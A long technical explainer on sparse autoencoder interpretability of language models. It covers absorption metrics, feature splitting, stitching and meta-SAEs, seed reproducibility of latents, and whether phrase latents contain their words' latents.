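To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which they calculate in four steps.

1. Find the main latents for a letter. There can be more than one, since an SAE may have one latent for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L", which is harmless because both are easy to label. They train a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and accept each extra latent if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
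2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is inactive. If a letter has more than 200 such words, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on each of these words, using a faster approximation to ablation called integrated gradients.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up.

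The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, which fits the theory because larger dictionaries have more latents for individual words, and these can absorb a letter. The rate was also higher at low L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious trend across layers. The team also trained its own SAEs on the first eight layers of Llama 3.2 1B (from Meta) and Qwen2 0.5B (from Alibaba). Absorption appeared in both models, and in TopK SAEs as well as those with an activity penalty.

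They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, which leaves room for judgement, but they report that the exact values matter little. For instance, they expect any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 to work as well as 1.0. Comparing the correct letter with the strongest wrong letter, instead of the average wrong letter, gave almost the same curve with slightly higher rates.

The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which a main latent is weakly active and words on which several latents together replace it. The measurement also stops working after about layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around that layer, the model copies the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it answers, so ablating a latent at the word then has little effect, whether or not absorption has occurred.

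Low recall is not a reliable measure of absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) revisited the first-letter task with 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The absorption rate barely correlated with the share of words that a letter's latent missed (0.15), but correlated strongly with the share that it missed and another latent took over (0.95). A latent can evidently miss a word for reasons other than absorption, such as being a poor detector of its letter.

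### Partial and shared absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) revised the metric for *SAEBench*, a benchmark that compares SAEs on eight measures. When they inspected examples by hand, they often found that the main latent was weakly active rather than inactive, and that several other latents made up the difference. In some SAEs, most cases were like this.

Their version drops the ablation and measures how much of the letter's direction each latent supplies. Let p be the probe direction, scaled to length 1. A latent with activity aᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ supplies aᵢ(dᵢ·p). Let M be the total from the main latents and A the total from the other latents that point towards p. The score for a word is

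$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

A word gets this score if the probe classifies it correctly and M is smaller than the amount of p in the model's activation. Otherwise its score is zero. The SAE's overall score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. The toy input on which the parent latent had an activity of 0.22 would score 0.78. The earlier metric would not count this input because the parent latent was active. The new metric also works at every layer.

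The method sets minimum values for how closely an absorbing latent must align with the probe and how much it must contribute, but the benchmark's settings effectively switch both off and put no limit on the number of absorbing latents. Because of superposition, an active latent unrelated to spelling can still point slightly towards p and add to A, so the score may be too high, whereas the original rate was too low.

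Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption in seven types of SAE, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries together, had the least absorption, and standard ReLU SAEs had the most. Absorption was lower at high L0. It increased as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. It also increased with dictionary size in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

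Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to absorption. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, reconstructed activations better than P-annealing SAEs, which change the sparsity penalty during training. But P-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption.

Later work gives figures for individual SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) ran the first-letter test on GPT-2 small and Mistral-7B in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a Matryoshka SAE as a baseline. In the table, the mean is the average absorption score. Full absorption is the share of words on which all the main latents fall below an activity threshold while another latent supplies a substantial part of the letter's direction. BatchTopK is the TopK variant that limits active latents across a batch.

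| SAE | Source | Mean | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, GPT-2 small | Dalili and Mahdavi | 25.3% | 21.4% |
| ReLU, Mistral-7B | Dalili and Mahdavi | 66.1% | 17.0% |
| Matryoshka | *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* | 22% | 25% |

In the Mistral SAE, latents other than the main ones supply about two thirds of the letter's direction on average, but the main latents are fully inactive on only 17% of words. Partial absorption is therefore more common there, and the original rate would not count it. The Matryoshka figures are odd. A word with no active main latent should score 100% under the published formula, so the mean should be at least as high as the share of full cases. The two measures presumably apply different conditions in practice.

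Small differences between SAEs deserve little weight. The Temporal SAE, a new type, had a mean score of 24%, compared with 22% for the Matryoshka SAE used as a baseline, with a spread of 16 percentage points around each figure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the benchmark by rerunning its metrics on the same SAE with different random seeds, checking them against synthetic SAEs with known answers, and testing whether they could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two metrics unrelated to absorption failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. The others were noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed.

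Rankings can also change between models. On GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi found that full absorption was lower in the BatchTopK SAE than in the Matryoshka SAE, the reverse of the order on Gemma. The effects of width and L0 are better supported, because they appeared in separate collections of SAEs and under both versions of the metric.

### Is the probe a fair standard?

When the probe and the latent disagree, both metrics count the latent as wrong. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses. If Gemma did not use the S direction on "short", latent 6510's inactivity there would not be much of an error.

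This objection fails for "short", because the ablations showed that the model's answer depended on the part of latent 1085 along the probe direction. The evidence is weaker for the other words counted in the absorption rate. For those words, the metric shows that one latent matters far more than the rest and has some component along the probe, but it doesn't include the second ablation, so it can't show that the latent's effect comes from this component. Neither the SAEBench scores nor any of the late-layer results include a causal test.

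Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by setting the main latent for a word's true first letter to zero and giving the main latent for another letter its usual activity. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often made the model name the new letter, so the main latents affect its answers. But the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this result, since another latent would still supply the original letter, but there could be other reasons.

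A causal test can show that the model uses a direction, but not that a latent's label is right. For each letter, Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. The tokens that activated this latent closely matched those starting with the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for B, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". They suggest that such latents respond to something like "the letter near the start". Under that description, many apparent false alarms would be correct activations, but an S latent's inactivity on "short" would still be an error, because "short" fits both descriptions.

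### Which latents take over

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also examined the latents that activate in place of a letter's main latent. In a TopK SAE with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the S latent failed to activate on 682 tokens that begin with S. Of these, 306 activated a latent for the fragment "st", which was also active on "estanding". Most of the absorbing latents they found were for words or word stems, often together with translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each accounted for about 1% of the tokens that the main latent missed, but together they accounted for 50% to 71%.

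They report that 99.99% of absorbing latents were not nested inside the letter's latent, meaning that neither latent's set of active tokens contained the other's. This is close to true by definition, since an absorbing latent is active where the main latent is not. A more informative result is that about half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents did not start with the letter. For example, a latent for "st" anywhere near the start of a word only partly overlaps with "starts with S". Absorption in real SAEs therefore extends beyond the strictly nested pairs for which the theory predicts it.

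The mechanism can also differ. In the toy models, the main latent's encoder stores the exception. In the TopK SAEs that Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied, the main latent's encoder usually responded to the missed token, but other latents responded more strongly and filled all the available places. The exception then comes from ranking the latents, as in a rule list, and examining the main latent's weights alone would not be enough to find it.

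Raising L0, the number of latents active at once, reduces this competition. As L0 rose, the probability that the parent latent was active when the child was active went from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe the last stage as polysemanticity, in which a latent responds to several unrelated things. A high L0 can therefore make a latent fire in cases it used to miss, but also in unrelated cases that its label doesn't cover.

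### Concepts other than spelling

First letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because every example of "starts with S" in these tests is a single token, and any common token may have its own latent. For broader concepts, fewer narrow latents might fire in place of the general one.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested ten other families of concepts in GPT-2 small: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They used ordinary text containing members of each family and compared three types of SAE, each with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120. The mean absorption score over three training runs was 46.4% for Matryoshka, 52.7% for TopK and 55.2% for BatchTopK. BatchTopK's score was more than twice its score on first letters, and its full absorption was also higher, at 29.6% against 21.4%. TopK scores varied widely between runs, with a standard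 deviation of 18 percentage points.

On these figures, absorption is at least as common for categories of meaning as for spelling, but some of it may have a different cause. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that a concept such as "month" occupies several dimensions, with the twelve months arranged in a ring. An SAE latent adds only one direction, so several latents may have to share the concept even if the network has no single "month" direction for them to absorb. A high score could then mean that one latent cannot represent the feature, or that a child latent has replaced its parent.

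The ten families are also lists of words, like the first-letter categories. A concept such as sarcasm depends on context, and no list of words defines it. Measuring absorption for such a concept would require labeling each passage, and people would disagree about many of the labels.

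## What changes when the dictionary is larger or trained again?

The person training an SAE chooses its number of latents and its random seed, and neither is a property of the network. If the latents were the network's own features, a larger dictionary would add missing features and leave the others unchanged, and training again with a different seed would recover the same features.

### One latent becomes several

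Anthropic trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer of a small language model and found that single latents in smaller dictionaries became groups of narrower latents in larger ones, which it called feature splitting. The main example was base64, a way of encoding arbitrary data, such as an image, as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

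Of the three latents, one preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that the strings it activated on decoded to ordinary text. The split between letters and digits matches a difference in the model's predictions. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so another digit is unlikely to follow a digit token, and the digit latent gives digits much less weight in predicting the next token.

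The labels overlap as written, because encoded text also contains letters. But none of the top examples for the letter and digit latents decoded to text. The label "letters in base64" may therefore be missing an exception, much like "starts with S", although top examples alone can't show whether it is.

Chanin and colleagues found a cleaner split, between lowercase and capital "L" latents, in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. In the probe test described earlier, adding the second latent clearly improved the result for L, but hardly at all for N. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, such splits were more common when fewer latents were active at once.

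Zhang, Lin and colleagues define splitting in terms of sets. Let θ be the set of inputs that activate the broad latent, and θ₁ to θᵣ the sets that activate the narrow ones. Then

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \;\text{ for } j \neq l$$

The narrow latents together cover the inputs that the broad one covered, with almost no overlap. The proposed explanation for the lack of overlap is sparsity, since any input covered by two of them would need two active latents instead of one.

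This is the partition from the first section. The descriptions "starts with lowercase l" and "starts with capital L" are each complete, so a reader can use either without knowing about the other. The dictionary no longer has a single latent for "starts with L", but the two can be combined to make one. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent remains and still appears to cover every case.

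Real splits are sometimes less tidy because the new latents overlap. In the discussion of their post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday latent in a GPT-2 dictionary with 768 latents. A dictionary with 49,152 latents had separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and the weekday latent's direction was close to the average of theirs. But the larger dictionary also had latents that responded to several days.

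### Narrow features or combinations of broad ones

Anthropic conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of very specific features. On this view, the network stores related features in nearly the same direction, and a small dictionary represents each cluster of them with one latent. The latents' effects on the output seemed consistent with this. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next, while a narrower latent for "the" in machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". One dictionary had more than a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts.

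These observations also fit a network with one feature for "the" and one for each topic. A large dictionary could then have a latent for each common combination of "the" and a topic. These latents would point in similar directions because they all include "the", and they would favour different nouns because they include different topics. On this account, the narrow latents come from the dictionary, and the network's own features are broader.

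*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such combinations with coloured shapes, using a hypothetical network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle).

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 3 colours and 3 shapes | 9 coloured shapes |
| Active on a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
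| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| Latents needed to find everything blue | 1 | 3 |

The nine latents are mutually exclusive, although colour and shape are independent in the data. This differs from absorption, where a child feature always comes with its parent, because neither "blue" nor "square" implies the other. The "blue" latent has split by shape and the "square" latent by colour, and "blue square" comes from both splits. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its technical-writing latents, which didn't form a tree because they both split and merged from one dictionary size to the next.

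We saw earlier that a third latent allows an SAE to represent two unrelated features, A and B, with only one latent active at a time. A simple encoder is enough to do this. If a and b are 1 when the features are present and 0 otherwise, the three latents can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The three latents have values 1, 0 and 0 when only A is present, and 0, 0 and 1 when A and B are both present. The first latent therefore means "A and not B". As with absorption, a negative encoder weight turns it off when B is present.

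In a small dictionary, a latent for a combination takes the place of something else. Suppose an SAE has only three latents and the network also has a rare feature C, which occurs alone. All three features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. The SAE can either give each feature a latent or use the three latents above and ignore C. Let q be the share of inputs with both A and B, r the share with C, and λ the price of activity. The combined latent reduces activity from 2 to 1.41 whenever A and B occur together, which saves about 0.59λq. Ignoring C adds a squared error of 1 whenever C occurs but saves the activity of its latent, for a net cost of (1 − λ)r. The combination is therefore better when

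$$0.59\,\lambda q > (1-\lambda)\,r$$

With λ at 0.1, this happens when C is less than about a fifteenth as common as A and B together. So a small SAE can have a latent for a common combination of features while missing a rare feature entirely.

With a fourth latent, the SAE can represent C and still have the combined latent, which lowers the loss however rarely A and B occur together. Extra latents can therefore both represent features that the smaller dictionary missed and recombine features it already had. The limit of this process, described earlier, is a dictionary with one latent for each data point.

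### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they developed a method called stitching. Because a reconstruction is a sum, a researcher can add the contribution of one latent from a larger SAE to the output of a smaller one. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE was probably already supplying it, and the stitched SAE now counts it twice.

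There are too many combinations of latents to test them all, so Leask and colleagues sort the latents by direction. For each latent i in the larger SAE, they find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one and call the latent novel if

$$\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{\text{large}}, d_j^{\text{small}}\right) < \theta$$

Otherwise, they call it a reconstruction latent. They set θ to 0.7 for eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents trained on GPT-2 small, and to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs. They chose both values after looking at how the error changed.

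Bussmann and Leask give the counts for the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries. They added the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents, one at a time, to the smaller dictionary's 768.

| Effect on the smaller SAE's error | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |

Nearly all the novel latents reduced the error, and adding all 657 reduced it by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller SAE responded to words like "suggest", "surely" and "protect", with cosine similarities of 0.35 or less. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE.

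The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. Its errors came partly from missing information, not only from describing things too coarsely. Leask and colleagues found novel latents at each of the four steps they examined, from 768 latents up to 12,288, and again between the Gemma Scope SAEs. A complete dictionary could still exist at some larger size, but they found no sign of one at any size they compared.

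Reconstruction latents are a less clear-cut category, since about a third of them also reduced the error. Leask and colleagues linked each one to every latent in the smaller SAE whose direction was similar enough, then swapped each group of linked latents together. Most swaps slightly increased the error, but almost all reduced the number of active latents. Some groups contained one broad latent and several narrow ones, as in ordinary splitting. In others, one latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

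The threshold can misclassify combinations. A latent that combines two perpendicular features of equal strength has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. One that combines three has a cosine of only 0.58 with each and counts as novel, even if the smaller SAE already has all three. The error test shows that such misclassifications were rare for the two smallest dictionaries, because adding such a latent should increase the error. They could be more common in larger dictionaries, which have more room for combinations.

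Leask and colleagues also report that the average number of active latents barely changed as the dictionaries grew, from 42.4 with 3,072 latents to 43.9 with 98,304, while the reconstruction error fell by about 40%. Novel latents increase the number active at once, and swapping in reconstruction latents reduces it, so the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. Across this range, the SAEs were far from having only one active latent per input.

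### Taking latents apart

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete. To test whether its latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions instead of on the network's activations. They call the second SAE a meta-SAE and its units meta-latents. The first SAE, trained on GPT-2 small, had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 meta-latents and represented each decoder direction as a sum of about four of them.

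For example, the latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports, words starting with R, and references to Ireland. Some meta-latents were less obvious, such as Californian cities in the latent for the Android operating system.

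The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. To check whether the meta-latents made sense as parts of latents, Leask and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe every latent and meta-latent. They then showed it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so recognising the general topic would often have been enough.

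The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. Much of the large dictionary can therefore be expressed using a small one, which is strong evidence that many of the large dictionary's latents are not atomic.

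The network may still have a feature for Einstein. Many people are famous German scientists, and the 45% of variance that the meta-SAE did not explain may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from the others. In the earlier example of absorption, the latent for "short" had the direction s + h. A meta-SAE could split it into "starts with S" and "short". The latent would still be a mixture, but both parts would be real features of the network, and one would be specific to the word.

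The first-letter parts of the Einstein and rugby latents look like the same effect, and suggest that latents for particular words often include the direction of the word's first letter, as latent 1085 did for "short". But a meta-SAE decomposes only the decoder directions, so it can't show whether the general "starts with E" latent fails to activate on "Einstein". Both latents could be active even if the Einstein latent includes some of the letter's direction. The meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, so its own units may be combinations too.

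### Training again from a different start

Anthropic's early results suggested that dictionaries were fairly reproducible. Anthropic trained two small language models from different random starting points and compared an SAE from each. The median latent's activity had a correlation of 0.72 with that of the most similar latent in the other SAE. The median neuron's correlation with its closest match in the other model was 0.46.

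A stricter test keeps the network and data fixed and changes only the SAE's random seed, which determines its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with two TopK SAEs of about 32,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160m. Because latents have no fixed order, they paired the two SAEs' latents one-to-one to maximise average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

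SAEs trained on Pythia with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared. Training more SAEs reduced the proportion of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

Some unmatched latents had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation accurately predicted when it would be active. Yet its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A clear, accurate label for a latent is therefore no reason to expect that another training run would produce the same latent.

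Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains most of the disagreement. Allowing more latents to be active reduces absorption, but in their tests it also reduced agreement between seeds. The evidence is indirect because the usual absorption test was not designed for the type of layer they studied.

Low agreement also occurs outside language models. *PhysSAE* (2026) compares SAEs for networks that solve physics equations and treats a mean cosine of about 0.35 between matched latents as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions. "Equally valid" is a strong claim, because two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well but differ in how closely they match the features the network uses.

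Leask and colleagues found much higher agreement between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, with 94% of latents having a match. They used SAEs with a penalty on activity instead of TopK, and they compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with an activity penalty than with TopK, so the type of SAE probably explains part of the gap.

### Unstable latents in a stable region

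Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this on a larger scale by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, and only their starting weights differed. For each latent, they counted how many other SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if in at most 5%.

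About 52% of the latents were stable, 10% were unstable and the rest fell in between. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing. The type of SAE made a large difference. In the table, variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activity threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active latents.

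| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAEs that reconstructed activations best were the least reproducible. With longer training, the unstable share of the TopK SAEs fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

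Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they more often responded to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of each kind, taking four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

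The directions of individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in another run, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in each run, so they were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE covers this region with different directions.

They used artificial data to show how this could happen. They generated 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run, but the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Any two non-parallel directions can describe every point in a plane, so an SAE has many ways to cover it, and little in its training favors the original 20.

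In GPT-2 the shared region is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents spanned about 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, or more than 450, while the stable ones spanned about 80%. Gerasimov and colleagues say the artificial example shows one possible cause of instability but doesn't prove that this cause accounts for every unstable latent.

### Several descriptions of the same activity

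Dictionaries of different sizes or random seeds give overlapping descriptions of the same activations. When the input is a blue square, a small dictionary's "blue" latent and a large dictionary's "blue square" latent are both active, and both labels are correct. Within the large dictionary, the "blue square" latent is never active at the same time as a latent for another coloured shape. The network may still represent colour and shape separately, so how the latents divide up its activity depends partly on the dictionary's size.

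Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. They tested how well the best single latent could identify labelled properties, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. Larger dictionaries did better on some datasets and worse on others. In another test, they removed up to 50 latents linked to one concept and checked whether only the probe for that concept lost accuracy. Larger dictionaries generally did worse on this test, though not at every step, as would happen if they spread a concept over more latents.

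The network still limits which descriptions are possible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared. Automatically written explanations could still score well on this untrained network, so checking agreement between seeds revealed a problem that the explanation scores did not.

Agreement between seeds doesn't show that a latent's label is complete. ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty were the most reproducible type in the GPT-2 comparison, but they also had the most absorption when Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs on Gemma. We would expect this if absorption lowers the training loss, because separate runs would then tend to learn the same exceptions. For example, a "starts with S" latent could reappear in every run and fail to activate on "short" each time.

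## Do the features of a phrase include the features of its words?

A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If latents worked like the rules in a set, the latents active on "yellow shovel" would include those active on "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this prediction. If S(x) is the set of latents active on x, it is

$$S(\text{yellow shovel}) \approx S(\text{yellow}) \cup S(\text{shovel})$$

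Unlike the first-letter task, this union test needs no probe and no list of correct answers, so it works for ordinary words as well as spelling. But a failure doesn't show whether the dictionary or the network is responsible.

### A case where the prediction holds

Bolik and colleagues first checked whether an SAE can pass under ideal conditions. They generated artificial activations in 50 dimensions from up to 100 nearly perpendicular features, each independently present on 20% of inputs. They trained ReLU SAEs with 8 to 100 latents on them, then gave each SAE one feature alone, a second feature alone, and both together. Recall was the share of expected latents that were active on the pair, and precision was the share of active latents that were expected.

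Both scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. The narrowest SAEs did worst, and their errors were mainly missing latents rather than unexpected ones. Bolik and colleagues suggest that hedging is the cause, because a latent that mixes several features can fall below its activation threshold when features combine.

They repeated the test in 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features. SAEs with far fewer latents than features failed, but scores rose sharply as the number of latents became comparable to the number of features. With 5,000 features, some SAEs with fewer latents than features still passed reliably. Wide SAEs also passed when the artificial features used directions from a real SAE's decoder.

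These features were independent, the case in which Dorrell's theory allows latents to be active together. The data contained no nested pairs like "short" and "starts with S". But the result does show that the drift towards combined latents, which the theory predicts for unlimited dictionaries, isn't inevitable at moderate sizes. Some of these SAEs passed even with 20 times as many latents as features.

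### Adding adjectives to a noun

For the test on real language, Bolik and colleagues assembled 200 nouns, each with five compatible adjectives describing properties such as colour, size or condition. They placed each noun in the sentence "This is a …", first alone and then with one to five adjectives before it. They compared the latents active at the noun itself and calculated the lost-latent rate:

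$$R = \frac{|S(\text{shovel}) \setminus S(\text{yellow shovel})|}{|S(\text{shovel})|}$$

This is the share of the latents active on the plain noun that are inactive when an adjective precedes it. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and five sizes of Gemma 3.

The rate was typically between 20% and 60%. With one adjective, it generally rose with depth and levelled off at about 50% in the later layers. Going from one adjective to five added roughly 20 percentage points, but the first adjective usually caused the largest single loss.

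The rate covers only half of the union test, because it doesn't check whether latents for "yellow" appear. It also counts every latent equally, however weakly it activated. A phrase could lose half of its noun's latents and still keep the strongest one, which a researcher might label "shovel".

If sets of latents change this much, the overlap between two sets may be a poor guide to how similar their meanings are. Bolik and colleagues tested this with words from classic psychology studies in which people rated how typical each item was of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). They grouped the words by shared latents and scored the groups against the human categories, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the smallest Gemma model, the best layer scored 0.42 using one SAE's latents and 0.47 using the model's raw activations. The raw activations did better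 in most models, though a few Gemma SAEs slightly outperformed them. Neither method reproduced the typicality ratings.

Latent sets still carry some meaning. When Bolik and colleagues compared 30,000 snippets of text by their shared latents, they found coherent groups, such as one about political conferences.

### Where the lost latents went

A latent missing from one layer may have been active in an earlier one. To check, Bolik and colleagues took the SAE from the layer where the loss occurred and applied it to the activations of all earlier layers. They also looked at each lost latent's value before the activation function to see whether it was near the threshold or strongly negative.

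| Model | Lost latents active in an earlier layer | Response at the noun, among those active earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 50–80% at the peak, in middle layers | mostly near zero |
| GPT-2 small | 50–80% at the peak, in middle layers | neither mostly near zero nor mostly negative |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 40% throughout | more often near zero than negative |
| Mistral 7B | about 80%, in the few layers tested | almost all negative |

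Bolik and colleagues examined Gemma 3 270M most closely. In that model, about 80% of the previously active latents were near zero at the noun, and few were negative. The researchers conclude that these latents were removed rather than suppressed by something pointing the opposite way. Most had earlier been active on the noun itself, not just on another word of the phrase.

The earlier-layer figures are approximate because an SAE can behave differently on activations from a layer it wasn't trained on, as Dorrell found with GPT-2 small.

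A near-zero response also doesn't prove that the network has dropped the feature. Under full absorption, the "starts with S" latent has a response of zero to "short" because its encoder has an exception for that word. A lost "shovel" latent's near-zero response could likewise be due to an exception in the encoder.

The differences between models may partly reflect the method. Gemma's SAEs have learned thresholds, which Bolik and colleagues used to define "near zero". For SAEs without learned thresholds, including Mistral's, they used a fixed cutoff of 0.1. If Mistral's latents usually have much larger values, a modest negative response would count as strongly negative. GPT-2's SAEs use TopK, so a latent can have a clearly positive response and still be inactive because other latents rank higher. This would explain why so few of GPT-2's lost latents fell into either category.

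### Interference, absorption or a change in the network

Interference is the simplest explanation. Decoder directions aren't perfectly perpendicular, so adding "yellow" could push a "shovel" latent below its threshold. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding up to 2,000 random decoder directions to the noun's activation, scaled so that their sum was as long as the activation. When the directions were added only in positive amounts, the losses were similar to the real ones in some layers. But in the Gemma models, the simulated losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, while the real ones grew with depth. The simulated losses also differed greatly across models, while the real ones were similar. Interference probably contributes, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

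Absorption would occur if a narrower latent replaced the "shovel" latent on "yellow shovel". Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, so they should lose noticeably fewer latents than other types if absorption were the main cause of the losses. Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar losses in Matryoshka and other SAEs.

This evidence is useful, but the effect of the SAE type can't be separated from the effect of the model, because all the Gemma 3 SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs and all the others belonged to different models. Matryoshka SAEs also reduce absorption without eliminating it. A better test would compare both types on the same layer of the same model.

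Another reason to doubt that absorption is the main cause is that a dictionary with 16,000 latents cannot have one for every adjective-noun pair. Phrases like "yellow shovel" are rare enough that few would have their own latent, though a latent for something broader, such as "damaged tool", could still absorb the features of the individual words.

The network itself may also represent the noun differently after an adjective. Early layers mostly process the current word, while later ones help predict the next, and different words are likely to follow "shovel" and "yellow shovel". This would explain why losses grow with depth and why many lost latents were active earlier. Bolik and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, in which latents depend on context and don't correspond directly to human concepts. They also found that automatic descriptions of lost latents were slightly less accurate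 than those of surviving ones, but the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

None of these experiments tests the explanation directly, but a probe for "shovel" could, much as the first-letter probes did. If the probe still responded to "yellow shovel" in a late layer while the latent was inactive, the gap would come from the dictionary. If the probe also stopped responding, the network would have changed its representation.

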